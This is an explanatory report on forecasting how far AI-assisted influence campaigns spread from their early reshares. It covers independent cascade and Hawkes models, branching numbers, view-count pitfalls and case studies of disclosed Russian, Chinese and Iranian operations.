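# Forecasting the reach of AI-generated influence campaigns from early reshares with independent cascade and Hawkes models

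## What does forecasting a campaign's reach mean?

Cascade forecasting means estimating how many times users will eventually share a social media post, based on its first minutes or hours. Forecasters can use two kinds of statistical model. An independent cascade model uses a map of who follows whom, and each person who shares the post has one chance to prompt each follower to share it too. A Hawkes model uses the timing of shares, and each new share temporarily raises the rate of further shares, much as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks.

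Both models assume that ordinary people act separately. Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), who present a Hawkes-type model for Twitter in *SEISMIC*, describe large outbreaks of sharing as the product of "uncoordinated actions of many individuals". Influence operations coordinate sharing on purpose, so how well such forecasts work for their posts is an open question.

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to sway public opinion through accounts or outlets that hide who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a recent example, in which operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts, most of them in English, promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. Some of the accounts that published the posts carried the institute's name, and others posed as ordinary users. OpenAI's models did not produce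 the institute's website, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled there were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The term "AI-generated campaign" often refers to this kind of mixture, in which a model writes the posts and people do much of the rest.

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for networks of fake accounts that try to steer public debate. The policy also forbids users to boost the popularity of content artificially. Artificial boosting is the bigger problem for forecasting, because the models use popularity in the first hour to predict reach. This report calls the practice coordinated amplification, which means reshares by accounts that act under common direction, whether software or people run them.

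### One post and its cascade

Suppose an operator runs an account that poses as a local news page. At 9:00 the operator posts a false claim there, written by a language model, that the town hospital will close. This is the seed post. Ana, who follows the page, reshares it to her own followers at 9:04, and Ben does the same at 9:12. At 9:15 a third account, which the operator owns and runs on a timer, reshares it too. Carla, who follows Ana, sees the post through her and reshares it at 9:25. Dev, who also follows Ana, reshares it at 9:50, and Ed, who follows Ben, reshares it at 10:30. Nobody reshares it after that.

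Each of these acts is a reshare, which platforms variously call a retweet, repost or share. The cascade is the seed post plus all the reshares that descend from it, of which there are six here. Ana, Ben and the operator's second account form the first generation, and Carla, Dev and Ed form the second.

Five of the six reshares are endogenous, meaning that someone saw the claim in the seed post or an earlier reshare and chose to pass it on. The 9:15 reshare is exogenous because its cause, the operator's schedule, lies outside the cascade. Hawkes models can include outside events. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) calls them "immigrants" and calls the events they trigger "offspring". But when the tutorial applies the model to retweets, it treats the original tweet as the only immigrant and sets the rate of outside arrivals to zero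 from then on. Under that rule, the 9:15 reshare counts as offspring, as if the post's appeal had caused it.

Most views come through even fewer reshares than this example suggests. In *Cascades*, Rotabi, Kamath and colleagues (2017) studied 16 days of Twitter's internal logs from the summer of 2016. About 67% of the tweets that users viewed in their timelines came directly from the author and another 27% came through a single reshare, so longer chains accounted for only a small share of views.

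### Reshares, views, people and persuasion

By evening the hospital post has six reshares. It might have 900 views from 600 different people, five of whom have come to believe it. These are four separate quantities, but reports on influence operations often treat them as interchangeable.

The view counter is the easiest metric to misread, because X tells users that it shows a post's "reach" even though it counts repeat views by the same person. According to X's *About view counts*, anyone who opens a post while logged in adds a view, looking again adds another, and reading the post on a computer and then on a phone counts as two. Authors' views of their own posts count too. In forecasting, it is better to use "reach" only for the number of distinct people who saw the content. Definitions of a view also differ. Rotabi and colleagues counted one only if the tweet stayed on the phone's screen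 long enough, which excluded tweets that a user scrolled past quickly.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for all four quantities in one well-documented case. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran the campaign around the 2016 US election. Users liked, retweeted or replied to its posts 1.4 million times. Twitter put the number of views at 288 million over two and a half months. Eady and colleagues roughly estimated that 32 million distinct US users had at least one of the agency's posts in their timelines over eight months, by applying the 63% they found in their survey to about 51 million American users. This is potential exposure, since a post in a timeline may go unread. Facebook announced that 126 million of its users could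 have seen Russian content over two years. That figure cannot be compared directly with Twitter's 288 million, because it counts people rather than views and covers a different period.

An average number of views per person would not convert views into people reached either, because exposure was so uneven. In the same survey, 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%.

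Eady and colleagues followed 1,496 respondents through the election campaign and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political attitudes or votes. Their central estimate was a change of −0.18 percentage points in support for Donald Trump, with an interval from −1.15 to +0.78. The data are observational and cover a single platform, so they cannot rule out effects by other routes. They do show that a campaign can have tens of millions of potential viewers without detectably changing their views or votes.

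As used for forecasting here, independent cascade and Hawkes models predict the number of reshares. Converting reshares to views requires an assumption about how many views each reshare brings, and that rate varies. Rotabi and colleagues divided views by tweets for cascades of different sizes. The ratio rose until cascades had about 32 reshares, then fell, and for the largest cascades it returned to its level for the smallest. They had expected some decline, because the followers of late resharers have often seen the post already. A single post can also differ greatly from the average. The Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* discusses a Facebook video of a Serbian protest that was passed off as a rally for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. Users shared the original hundreds of times and viewed it about 100,000 times, which is between 100 and 500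 views per share.

Forecasting how many distinct people a campaign reaches also requires an assumption about how much the audiences of different resharers overlap. No version of either model measures persuasion. A reshare shows only that an account passed something on, and people also reshare things they doubt or want to mock.

### From the first reshares to the final count

A forecaster estimates a post's final number of reshares from those made during an observation window, a chosen period that starts when the post goes up. The inputs are the time of each reshare in that window and the number of followers each resharer has. For the hospital post, a 30-minute window contains four reshares, and a correct forecast at 9:30 would be a final total of six.

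Zhao and colleagues define the task this way. Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, instead use a machine-learning model to predict only the reshares that arrive after a 30-minute window closes, which would be two in the example. This target is useful because it gives a forecaster no credit for reshares already recorded. Gupta and colleagues also warn that growth in the recorded cascade differs from the number of people who encountered a claim.

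The forecast depends above all on a post's infectiousness, the probability that a person who is exposed to the post will reshare it. In these models, infectiousness represents how much the post interests people. Nobody can observe it directly, so a forecaster estimates it by comparing the reshares so far with the number of people the post has probably reached, allowing for those who have not yet had time to react. Four reshares from 400 exposed followers suggest a more infectious post than four from 40,000.

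Infectiousness and audience size determine the branching number, which is the average number of further reshares that one reshare directly causes. If resharers have 200 followers on average, none of whom has seen the post before, and 0.25% of those followers pass it on, the branching number is 0.5. If 0.45% pass it on, it is 0.9. The threshold is 0.5%, where each reshare causes one more on average.

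The expected size of the whole cascade follows from adding up the generations. Start with one post and write *n* for the branching number. The post causes *n* reshares on average, each of these causes *n* more, which makes *n*² in the second generation, and the third has *n*³. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), a paper on the popularity of online content, uses the same count. As long as *n* is below one, the sum has a simple value:

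1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *n*)

With a branching number of 0.5, the series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... approaches 2. With 0.9, the terms of the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... shrink much more slowly, and the sum approaches 10. The same multipliers apply to larger starts. If a campaign starts with 100 reshares, the expected total, including those 100, is 200 with a branching number of 0.5 and 1,000 with 0.9.

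| Branching number | Expected total from one post | Share of the total in the seed post and first four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 23% |

The table also shows that forecasts become more sensitive to the branching number as it approaches one. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the expected total by about a tenth, from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total. A few extra reshares in the first half hour, whatever their source, can therefore change a forecast much more when the estimated branching number is already close to one.

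Below one, a cascade is subcritical and dies out. Above one, it is supercritical, meaning each generation is larger than the last, and the formula no longer gives a finite answer. Real cascades always end because the supply of users is finite and posts go stale. Zhao and colleagues therefore let infectiousness change over time, and hold that nobody can predict the final size accurately while a cascade is still in its explosive phase.

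### Who wants such forecasts, and how soon

Platforms have more suspect posts than their reviewers can check. Meta ranks content for human review by how much harm it could do, how likely it is to break the rules and how quickly users are sharing it. Sharing speed describes a post's current spread, but a forecast would let reviewers rank posts by how much further spread they could prevent. Gupta and colleagues propose their 30-minute estimate for this kind of review queue.

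Fact-checkers want early warning because their work is slow. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a finding that, during the 2022 US midterm elections, the median institutional fact-check came out four days after the false narrative first appeared. Community Notes, the system through which users of X write and rate corrections, is faster, but its notes still appear on average 26 hours after the post. Historically, about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by the time a note became visible. Some of the people who would use forecasts hope for much earlier warning than an hour's reshares can give. In an interview with Ballon for *What If We Could See Disinformation Coming?*, Patrick Gerard of the University of Southern California speaks of giving journalists three or seven days to prepare a rebuttal. Gerard's system predicts when a rumour will jump from one platform to another,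 which is a separate problem from predicting the size of a single cascade.

Analysts of influence operations have mostly judged spread after the fact. OpenAI placed the Russian campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which sorts operations by whether they have moved across platforms and into authentic audiences. Chung, Chaddha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* that defenders will always be late if they wait for a narrative to spread, and they list Hawkes processes among the tools for modelling that spread.

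The time available to act on a forecast depends on the platform. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), researchers tracked posts from 2,551 US news pages on Facebook and found that 90% of all engagement came within 30 hours. Posts that were removed had been up for a median of 21 hours. The researchers estimated that these removals prevented only 21% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have drawn. They could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had removed a given post, but the effect of the timing on engagement is the same in either case.

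Twitter was faster still. For *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly checked the view counts of thousands of tweets. Views arrived at their highest rate 72 seconds after posting, on average. The median tweet had roughly a quarter of its first day's views after 20 minutes and half within about 80 minutes. A longer observation window gives a model more reshares to learn from, but more people see the post before a warning can reach them. These figures describe ordinary tweets, half of which had seven views or fewer after half an hour. The rare post that keeps spreading for days gives reviewers more time, if they can identify it early.

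## How far have AI-generated influence campaigns spread?

Before a post has any reshares, a forecaster can only go by how similar posts have done. Most of the AI-assisted influence campaigns that companies and journalists exposed in 2025 and 2026 drew little attention on social media, which suggests that a new one will reach a very small audience. The campaigns that spread furthest did so mainly by getting stories into news outlets, a route that cascade models do not cover.

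Data on the spread of AI-generated influence campaigns is incomplete because the companies that expose them seldom publish reshare counts and often describe the response as "low" or "minimal" without giving a number.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI, which reported most of the recent cases, grades campaigns on the six-level Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank.

| Category | Meaning | AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI placed there |
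|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, and no sign of spread beyond the first community | "Data Center Bandwagon" (China) |
| 2 | Several platforms with little pick-up by real people, or one platform with some | "High Five"; "Nine–emdash Line" (China); Iranian comment campaign |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to authentic audiences | International Burke Institute (Russia), at the lower end |
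| 4 | Spread from social media into news media | "Sponsored Discontent" (China); Iranian article campaign |
| 5 | Prominent people repeat or respond to the content | "Dark Clark" (Russia) |
| 6 | A policy response or a call for violence follows | None reported |

The grades do not show how many people a campaign reached. A campaign can reach Category 4 through a planted article that 200 people read, while one whose video gets a million views on a single platform may rank no higher than Category 2.

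None of the campaigns in OpenAI's first report on influence operations scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. By October 2026, OpenAI had exposed 30 operations in two and a half years, and few had scored above 2, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

### Posts and comments that few people noticed

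The most precise view counts come from OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), which covers a Russian operation that aimed AI-generated videos at audiences in Africa and the UK. Fifty videos on YouTube drew 255,000 views, an average of 5,100 each, but views of single videos ranged from 87 to 63,300, so the average is a poor guess for any one of them. OpenAI reported no sign of resharing.

High Five's operators tried to flood the comment sections of Facebook posts, but their comments did worse. None that OpenAI found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none. On TikTok, the fake comments clustered around five channels that the operators ran. OpenAI advised caution about those channels' figures because so much of the commenting was inauthentic. The Chinese operation in OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) posted on several platforms about Hong Kong, US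 politics and the South China Sea, and also got little or no engagement. Another Chinese group, covered in SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, used ChatGPT to write posts blaming AI data centres for rising US electricity prices. OpenAI put that case in Category 1.

The International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli expert body promoted by operators in Russia, did somewhat better. Its posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram typically drew few views, and its official accounts had few subscribers. But the operators also had Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI found that one operator had generated logos for a dozen channels. If all twelve were that large, they would have had 120,000 to 240,000 subscriptions between them. The number of people would be smaller, since one person can follow several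 channels and some followers may be fake. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026), Jessica Brandt called the reach modest and thought it more notable that the operation had built a credible-looking institution with its own index, research papers and list of experts.

In September 2026, *The New York Times* described campaigns in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant prompting, ran the accounts themselves. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, US officials and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The groups used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Their agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events.

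Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, one of the firms, said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, with little success by Sellek's account. He also says the work was defensive research, which gives the company a reason to play down its effect. Still, his account suggests that the number of accounts behind a campaign is a poor measure of its reach.

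### Stories that reached news outlets

OpenAI disclosed its two highest-impact cases on October 8, 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Both operations hid behind invented people or institutions that journalists and editors believed were real.

The Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" comes close to a controlled comparison because the same operators tried two methods. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict, which they pitched to editors under seven fake names. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, as Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew relatively few likes, views or replies.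 OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

That rating does not show how many people read the articles. An outlet's followers are only its potential audience, and Johnson adds that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. Readership is also uncertain for Sponsored Discontent, an earlier Chinese operation that placed long articles critical of the US in Latin American media, perhaps by paying for them. OpenAI thought these articles might have reached a much wider audience than the operation's social media posts, but could not measure the engagement.

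The Russian operation "Dark Clark" is the only one OpenAI has placed in Category 5. The operators appear to have controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also made fake leaked documents and audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a clip in which a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to shut off La Paz's water supply. The government officially denied the claim.

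The operators claimed another success in Peru. In an internal report, they said they had used a fake email address for a Lima education authority to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

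Dark Clark's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and the centre's employees produced most of its published material. Category 5 therefore does not measure the reach of AI-written posts.

OpenAI sees the same pattern across its cases. Efforts to place false stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than efforts that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). For a cascade forecast, a news story is an exogenous event. It can start many new cascades at once, from accounts with large followings, and a forecaster could not have predicted it from the early reshares of the operators' own posts.

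### Matryoshka's celebrity videos

Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload and Storm-1679, is a Russian network of bots, trolls and anonymous outlets. The security company Recorded Future (2024) found that the network targeted journalists, fact-checkers and researchers as well as the public. The network sent them emails and fake fact-checks, put real media organisations' brands on its content and used AI-generated voiceovers.

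In September 2026 the network turned to the US midterm elections. *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (The Insider, 2026) describes 16 videos, using details from researchers at Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots. At least eight posts on X on September 11 and 12 each included two of the videos. The videos had the CNN logo and appeared to show celebrities, including Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd, calling Democrats criminals and paedophiles. Some attacked individual candidates, such as Roy Cooper in North Carolina. Every video ended with an appeal to share it.

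In October two members of the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, blamed Russia for an online campaign against candidates (Meduza, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote*, 2026). Both are Democrats, the party that the campaign's videos attacked. By November the network had moved on to Spain's general election, with videos made to look like major media reports (The Insider, *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election*, 2026).

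It is much less clear how many people watched the celebrity videos. The Insider gave no view counts and withheld links to the posts to avoid spreading them. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that bots had inflated the videos' view counts, so the counts don't reliably show how many people watched.

Fake views are easy to get. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, bought fake engagement on seven platforms to test their defences. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement, about three per account. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, the highest rate in the series of tests, but fake engagement remained cheap. X counts repeat views, so an operator there may not need many accounts.

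An inflated view count can make an early forecast of a post's reach too low. Suppose 400 people have seen a post and four of them have reshared it, so its infectiousness is 1%. If bots add 3,600 views and the forecaster treats the view count as the number of people exposed, the estimated infectiousness falls to 0.1%.

A forecaster who extrapolates from view counts makes the opposite error and overestimates the human audience. Pfeffer and colleagues put the share of first-day views that arrive within 20 minutes at a quarter, so a simple rule is to multiply the 20-minute count by four. A count of 4,000 gives a forecast of 16,000 views. But if only 400 of the 4,000 came from people, the same rule gives 1,600 human views.

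The mistake can then go unnoticed, because the forecast is checked against the same counter. If the operator keeps adding nine fake views for every real one, the counter will show 16,000 after a day and the forecast will look perfect. A forecaster who recognised the bots and correctly predicted 1,600 real views would seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. A model trained on many such posts will learn to predict how many views the operator buys. Collecting more posts of the same kind does not help, because fake views inflate both the early counts used as input and the final counts used to check the forecast.

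Forecasting reshares avoids relying on view counts, but the forecast reflects audience response only if the reshares are organic. Matryoshka's bots post content as well as view it. The network runs many fake profiles that publish dozens of posts a day, and it releases identical content on several platforms at once. A sudden burst of activity may therefore reflect the release schedule rather than how viewers responded.

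### Does AI-made content spread further than other misinformation?

According to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of influence campaigns, but its effect on public opinion remains an open question. Neither change guarantees a larger audience per post. Better language may make a post more convincing without bringing it more readers, and an operator who publishes ten times as many posts without gaining followers may just divide the same attention among them. OpenAI thought its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

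A direct comparison would measure how far AI-generated posts and other false posts spread. Posts with Community Notes on X are a convenient sample, but they exclude posts that nobody noticed, because someone has to see a post before writing a note on it, and other users have to rate the note. The sample is convenient because users have already marked the posts as misleading and often explain in the note that an image or video is AI-generated.

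Comparing only posts that attracted notes can reverse the answer. For example, operators might publish 1,000 AI-generated posts and 100 handmade ones, with ten of each attracting notes. If the noted AI posts average 50,000 views and the noted handmade ones 40,000, AI content seems to spread further. But if the remaining posts got almost no views, the average over everything published is about 500 for the AI posts and 4,000 for the handmade ones. The comparison of noted posts is useful to a reviewer whose queue holds only posts users have already flagged, but forecasting a post's reach at publication requires the average over all posts.

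An obvious deepfake may also get a note sooner than a misleading sentence, which takes research to refute, and a note may not mention that a video is AI-generated if the note's writer doesn't notice it. Each of these factors could cause a difference in spread between the two groups.

### Are the successes going unseen?

All these cases involve operators who were caught, which limits them as evidence. Skilled operators may escape notice, in which case the known campaigns are mostly failures and the true average reach is higher.

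This has some merit, because OpenAI can observe only those who use its models, and the groups in the *New York Times* investigation ran downloadable models outside any such company's view. Dark Clark, a fairly successful operation, went months without a public attribution. In March 2026 the fact-checkers at Lupa Media reported on a false TikTok video about Ecuador that OpenAI later linked to the operation, and OpenAI published its account of who was behind it in October. Early bans also bias the record, because they stop campaigns before they have had time to grow, so their recorded reach is lower than it might have become.

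But a false story that spreads widely also draws fact-checks and official denials, which give investigators leads. A campaign with no readers can fail without anyone noticing it, so the undetected campaigns must include many failures too.

Claims about large hidden networks are hard to check. After Ukrainian drones struck data centres of the Russian company Yandex in October 2026, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone silent in Western political communities, including the one around the German party AfD. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* (2026) traced the most cited chart to a measure of web-crawler traffic, which does not count social media accounts. In the AfD community, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts on the Sunday after the strikes began, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts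 a week earlier. This drop was well within the usual variation. The counts refute the claim that activity collapsed, but they cannot rule out hidden operators, who may never have depended on Yandex.

One of OpenAI's 30 operations, or about 3%, reached Category 5. Even if the 30 were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 17%. Selection could also make the observed rate too low. If investigators were three times as likely to find a failure as a success, there would be three successes for every 29 failures, and the true rate would be about 9%. For half of all campaigns to reach Category 5, failures would have to be 29 times as easy to find.

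A forecaster might reasonably give a new campaign a few per cent chance, perhaps as much as one in ten, of breaking out on that scale. The chance for any single post is far lower, because a campaign may break out through only a handful of its many posts. Before a new post has any reshares, the sensible forecast of its reach is close to zero, with a small probability of a very large outcome.

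## How does an independent cascade model forecast spread?

An independent cascade model gives each follower of an account that shares a post a separate chance of resharing it. A forecaster who knows this probability for every link between accounts can simulate the rest of the cascade thousands of times to estimate its likely size. But a platform has millions of links, and a new post provides almost no data about any one of them, so forecasters often use a single probability for all the links a post might travel along. When researchers tested this simpler version on Twitter data in the 2010s, it produced far too many giant cascades.

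### The rules

The model uses a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an account, and an arrow, or edge, runs from each account to each of its followers because posts travel in that direction. Each edge has a probability between 0 and 1.

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) set out the standard rules in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*. Here, an account is active if it has posted or reshared the item and inactive otherwise. An account that has just become active gets only one attempt to activate each follower who is still inactive, and the attempt succeeds with the probability assigned to the edge between them. If it succeeds, the follower becomes active in the next step and makes its own attempts. The outcome of one attempt does not change the probability that another succeeds. The process ends when no new account becomes active.

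Kempe and colleagues credited the idea to three marketing researchers. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2001), in *Using Complex Systems Analysis to Advance Marketing Theory Development*, simulated 1,000 consumers deciding whether to adopt a new product. In each period, a consumer who has not yet adopted it does so with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*k*

Here *p* is the chance that advertising or another outside influence persuades the consumer, *q* is the chance that a given earlier adopter does, and *k* is the number of earlier adopters. The product (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*k* is the chance that all of these influences fail. With *q* at 0.0005 and 500 earlier adopters, word of mouth alone gives a 22% chance of adoption.

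In this early model, adopters tried again in every period, whereas the 2003 rules allow only one attempt. The 2003 rules also have no counterpart to *p*. Once the cascade has started, an account can become active only through an account it follows, so the model attributes a reshare that an operator scheduled in advance to the influence of a followed account.

Kempe and colleagues wanted to know which people a company should give free samples to. Comparing two groups of people requires forecasting how many others each group would eventually win over.

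### A small example

Suppose that B, C and D follow A, that E and F follow B, and that every edge has a probability of 0.2, which is far higher than on a real platform. When A posts something, B, C and D each reshare it with probability 0.2, which gives 0.6 expected reshares. E and F can reshare it only if B does, so each has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The expected total is 0.6 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.68 reshares.

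Now suppose B reshared the post, while C and D saw it but did not. Only E and F might still reshare it, each with a probability of 0.2, so the expected number of further reshares is 0.4. The most likely result is still no further reshares, with a probability of 0.64. The probability of one is 0.32, and the probability of two is 0.04.

The independence assumption matters if E follows C as well as B. At the start of the cascade, the post can then reach E by two routes, each of which succeeds with probability 0.04 and fails with probability 0.96. The routes share no edges, so their failures are independent under the model's rules. Both fail with probability 0.96², so E reshares with probability 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784. Adding the two routes' probabilities would give 0.08, which double-counts the case where both succeed.

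This calculation gives E a new chance to reshare the post each time it arrives. *There is something beyond the Twitter network* (Pacuk, Sankowski and colleagues, 2016) used a variant in which each account decides only once, when it first sees the post. E's chance is then 0.2 times the chance that B or C reshares it, or 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. The gap widens with more exposures. If ten accounts that E follows had all reshared the post, E's chance would be 89% under the standard rules and 20% under the single-decision variant. How people respond to repeated exposure depends on what their feeds show them, which is a problem for the assumed network.

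### From past cascades to a forecast

A real follower graph has too many overlapping routes for hand calculation, so forecasters simulate:

1. Estimate the probability on each edge from past cascades.
2. Mark the accounts that have already reshared the new post as active, and remove the edges on which an attempt has failed.
3. Play out the rest of the cascade many times, drawing each remaining attempt at random.
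4. Count the reshares in each run. The average is the expected size, and the share of runs above 1,000, for example, is the chance of exceeding 1,000 reshares.

Kempe and colleagues showed that a computer can make all the random draws for a run in advance. It flips a weighted coin for each edge, keeps the edge as "live" if the flip succeeds and deletes it otherwise. An account ends up active exactly when a path of live edges leads to it from a starting account. *Real-time Topic-aware Influence Maximization Using Preprocessing* (2014) describes a convenient method that draws a number between 0 and 1 for each edge and calls the edge live if the number is no higher than the edge's probability. A forecaster can then keep the same draws, raise all the probabilities slightly and see how much the forecast changes.

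*Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026) gives a new bound on how many live-edge graphs a computer must sample to choose good starting accounts. This bound grows in proportion to the number of steps a post may travel, but only logarithmically with the number of accounts in the network. Rotabi and colleagues found that few timeline views on Twitter come through more than one reshare, so a few steps account for most views there. Computing power is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding the right probabilities.

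Step 2 is also harder than it looks, because people who haven't reshared a post yet may still do so. Suppose that half of the people who will ever reshare a post do so within 30 minutes of seeing it. C started with a 0.2 chance of resharing, split equally between the first 30 minutes and later, and saw the post 30 minutes ago without resharing it. That rules out an early reshare, so C's remaining chance is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. If D is in the same position, the forecast in the original example rises from 0.4 further reshares to 0.62.

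The standard model measures time in steps, not minutes, so this correction needs a continuous-time version. Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Schölkopf (2013), in *Modeling Information Propagation with Survival Theory*, showed that in such a version each active account a person follows adds to that person's momentary rate of resharing, much as each past event adds to the rate of new events in a Hawkes model.

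### Learning the probabilities

If E follows only B and has reshared ten of the 50 posts B reshared, the estimated probability that E passes on a post from B is about 0.2. If E follows both B and C, and both reshared a post just before E did, the record does not show which one prompted E.

The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which chooses the probabilities that make the whole record of past cascades most probable. Each ambiguous case contributes a factor of 1 − (1 − *p*B)(1 − *p*C), the chance that at least one attempt succeeded. Whenever B reshared something and E did not, B's failed attempt contributes a factor of 1 − *p*B, so inaction counts as evidence too. Netrapalli and Sanghavi (2012) showed in *Finding the Graph of Epidemic Cascades* that this calculation splits into a separate problem for each account, which makes it manageable on a large network.

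The method needs many past cascades. A single cascade tests each edge at most once, and it never tests the edges that lead out of accounts that stayed inactive. Netrapalli and Sanghavi therefore ruled out learning the graph from one cascade. They proved that the number of times an account must become active before its influencers can be reliably identified grows at least in proportion to how many influencers it has, and that the square of the number of influencers is enough. *Estimating Diffusion Network Structures* (2014) shows that the number of cascades needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

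Those results concern finding which edges matter, but forecasting also requires estimating each edge's probability. *Network Inference and Influence Maximization from Samples* (2021) gives a guarantee that requires four times as many cascades to halve the permitted error. Real reshare probabilities are so small that the permitted error must be tiny too. To measure a reshare probability of 0.45% on a single edge with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, a forecaster would need to observe whether the follower reshared each of about 4,500 posts.

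A post that is half an hour old provides one trial per edge. It may have reached thousands of followers and drawn four reshares, which is enough to roughly estimate one probability shared by all edges, but not a separate one for each edge. Separate probabilities must be estimated from past cascades. A fake account opened last week has no such history, and if bots took part in the past cascades, their behaviour distorts the estimates for every account.

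### Adding topics

A follower who passes on news about hospitals may ignore news about football, so one fixed probability per edge is too crude. Yu, Gupta and Kolar (2017), in *Estimation of a Low-rank Topic-Based Model for Information Cascades*, account for these interests in a continuous-time version of the model. Each post has a set of topic weights that add up to one, and each account has an influence score and a receptivity score for every topic. For each topic, the model multiplies the sender's influence, the topic's weight in the post and the follower's receptivity. The sum of these products over all topics is the rate at which the post passes along that edge.

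A post might be 70% about health and 30% about local politics. B has influence scores of 0.5 on health and 0.2 on politics, and E has receptivity scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The rate is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.146. If the rate is per hour, E has a 14% chance of resharing within an hour of B. For a purely political post, the rate falls to 0.02 and the chance to 2%.

This design also reduces the number of unknowns. A network of 10,000 accounts has almost 100 million possible edges, but with ten topics Yu and colleagues' model needs only 200,000 scores, though these still have to be estimated from past cascades. Each new post then adds only its ten topic weights, which Yu and colleagues suggest estimating from the accounts that have spread it so far.

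*RA-ICM* (2024) lists other researchers' versions of the model, which also account for communities, location, emotions and group polarisation. These additions can improve a forecast if past reshares reflect what people care about. An account that reshares whatever its operator chooses will also receive receptivity scores, but those scores reflect the operator's plans.

### The branching-process shortcut

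The opposite approach gives every follower the same probability, *C*, and ignores who is connected to whom. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) derived the consequences from the number of accounts each user follows (*j*) and the number of followers each user has (*k*).

A post is more likely to reach people who follow many accounts. Someone who follows 500 accounts is ten times as likely to be among a random author's followers as someone who follows 50. Users of each type therefore appear among a post's recipients in proportion to their number multiplied by *j*, the number of accounts they follow. Every recipient reshares with the same probability, so the resharers have the same mix of types as the recipients.

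A resharer with *k* followers then causes *ℓ* further reshares with the binomial probability

[*k*! / (*ℓ*!(*k* − *ℓ*)!)] × *C*^*ℓ* × (1 − *C*)^(*k* − *ℓ*)

The average of this distribution is *Ck*. Averaging again over the mix of resharers gives the branching number:

*n* = *C* × (average of *j* × *k*) / (average of *j*)

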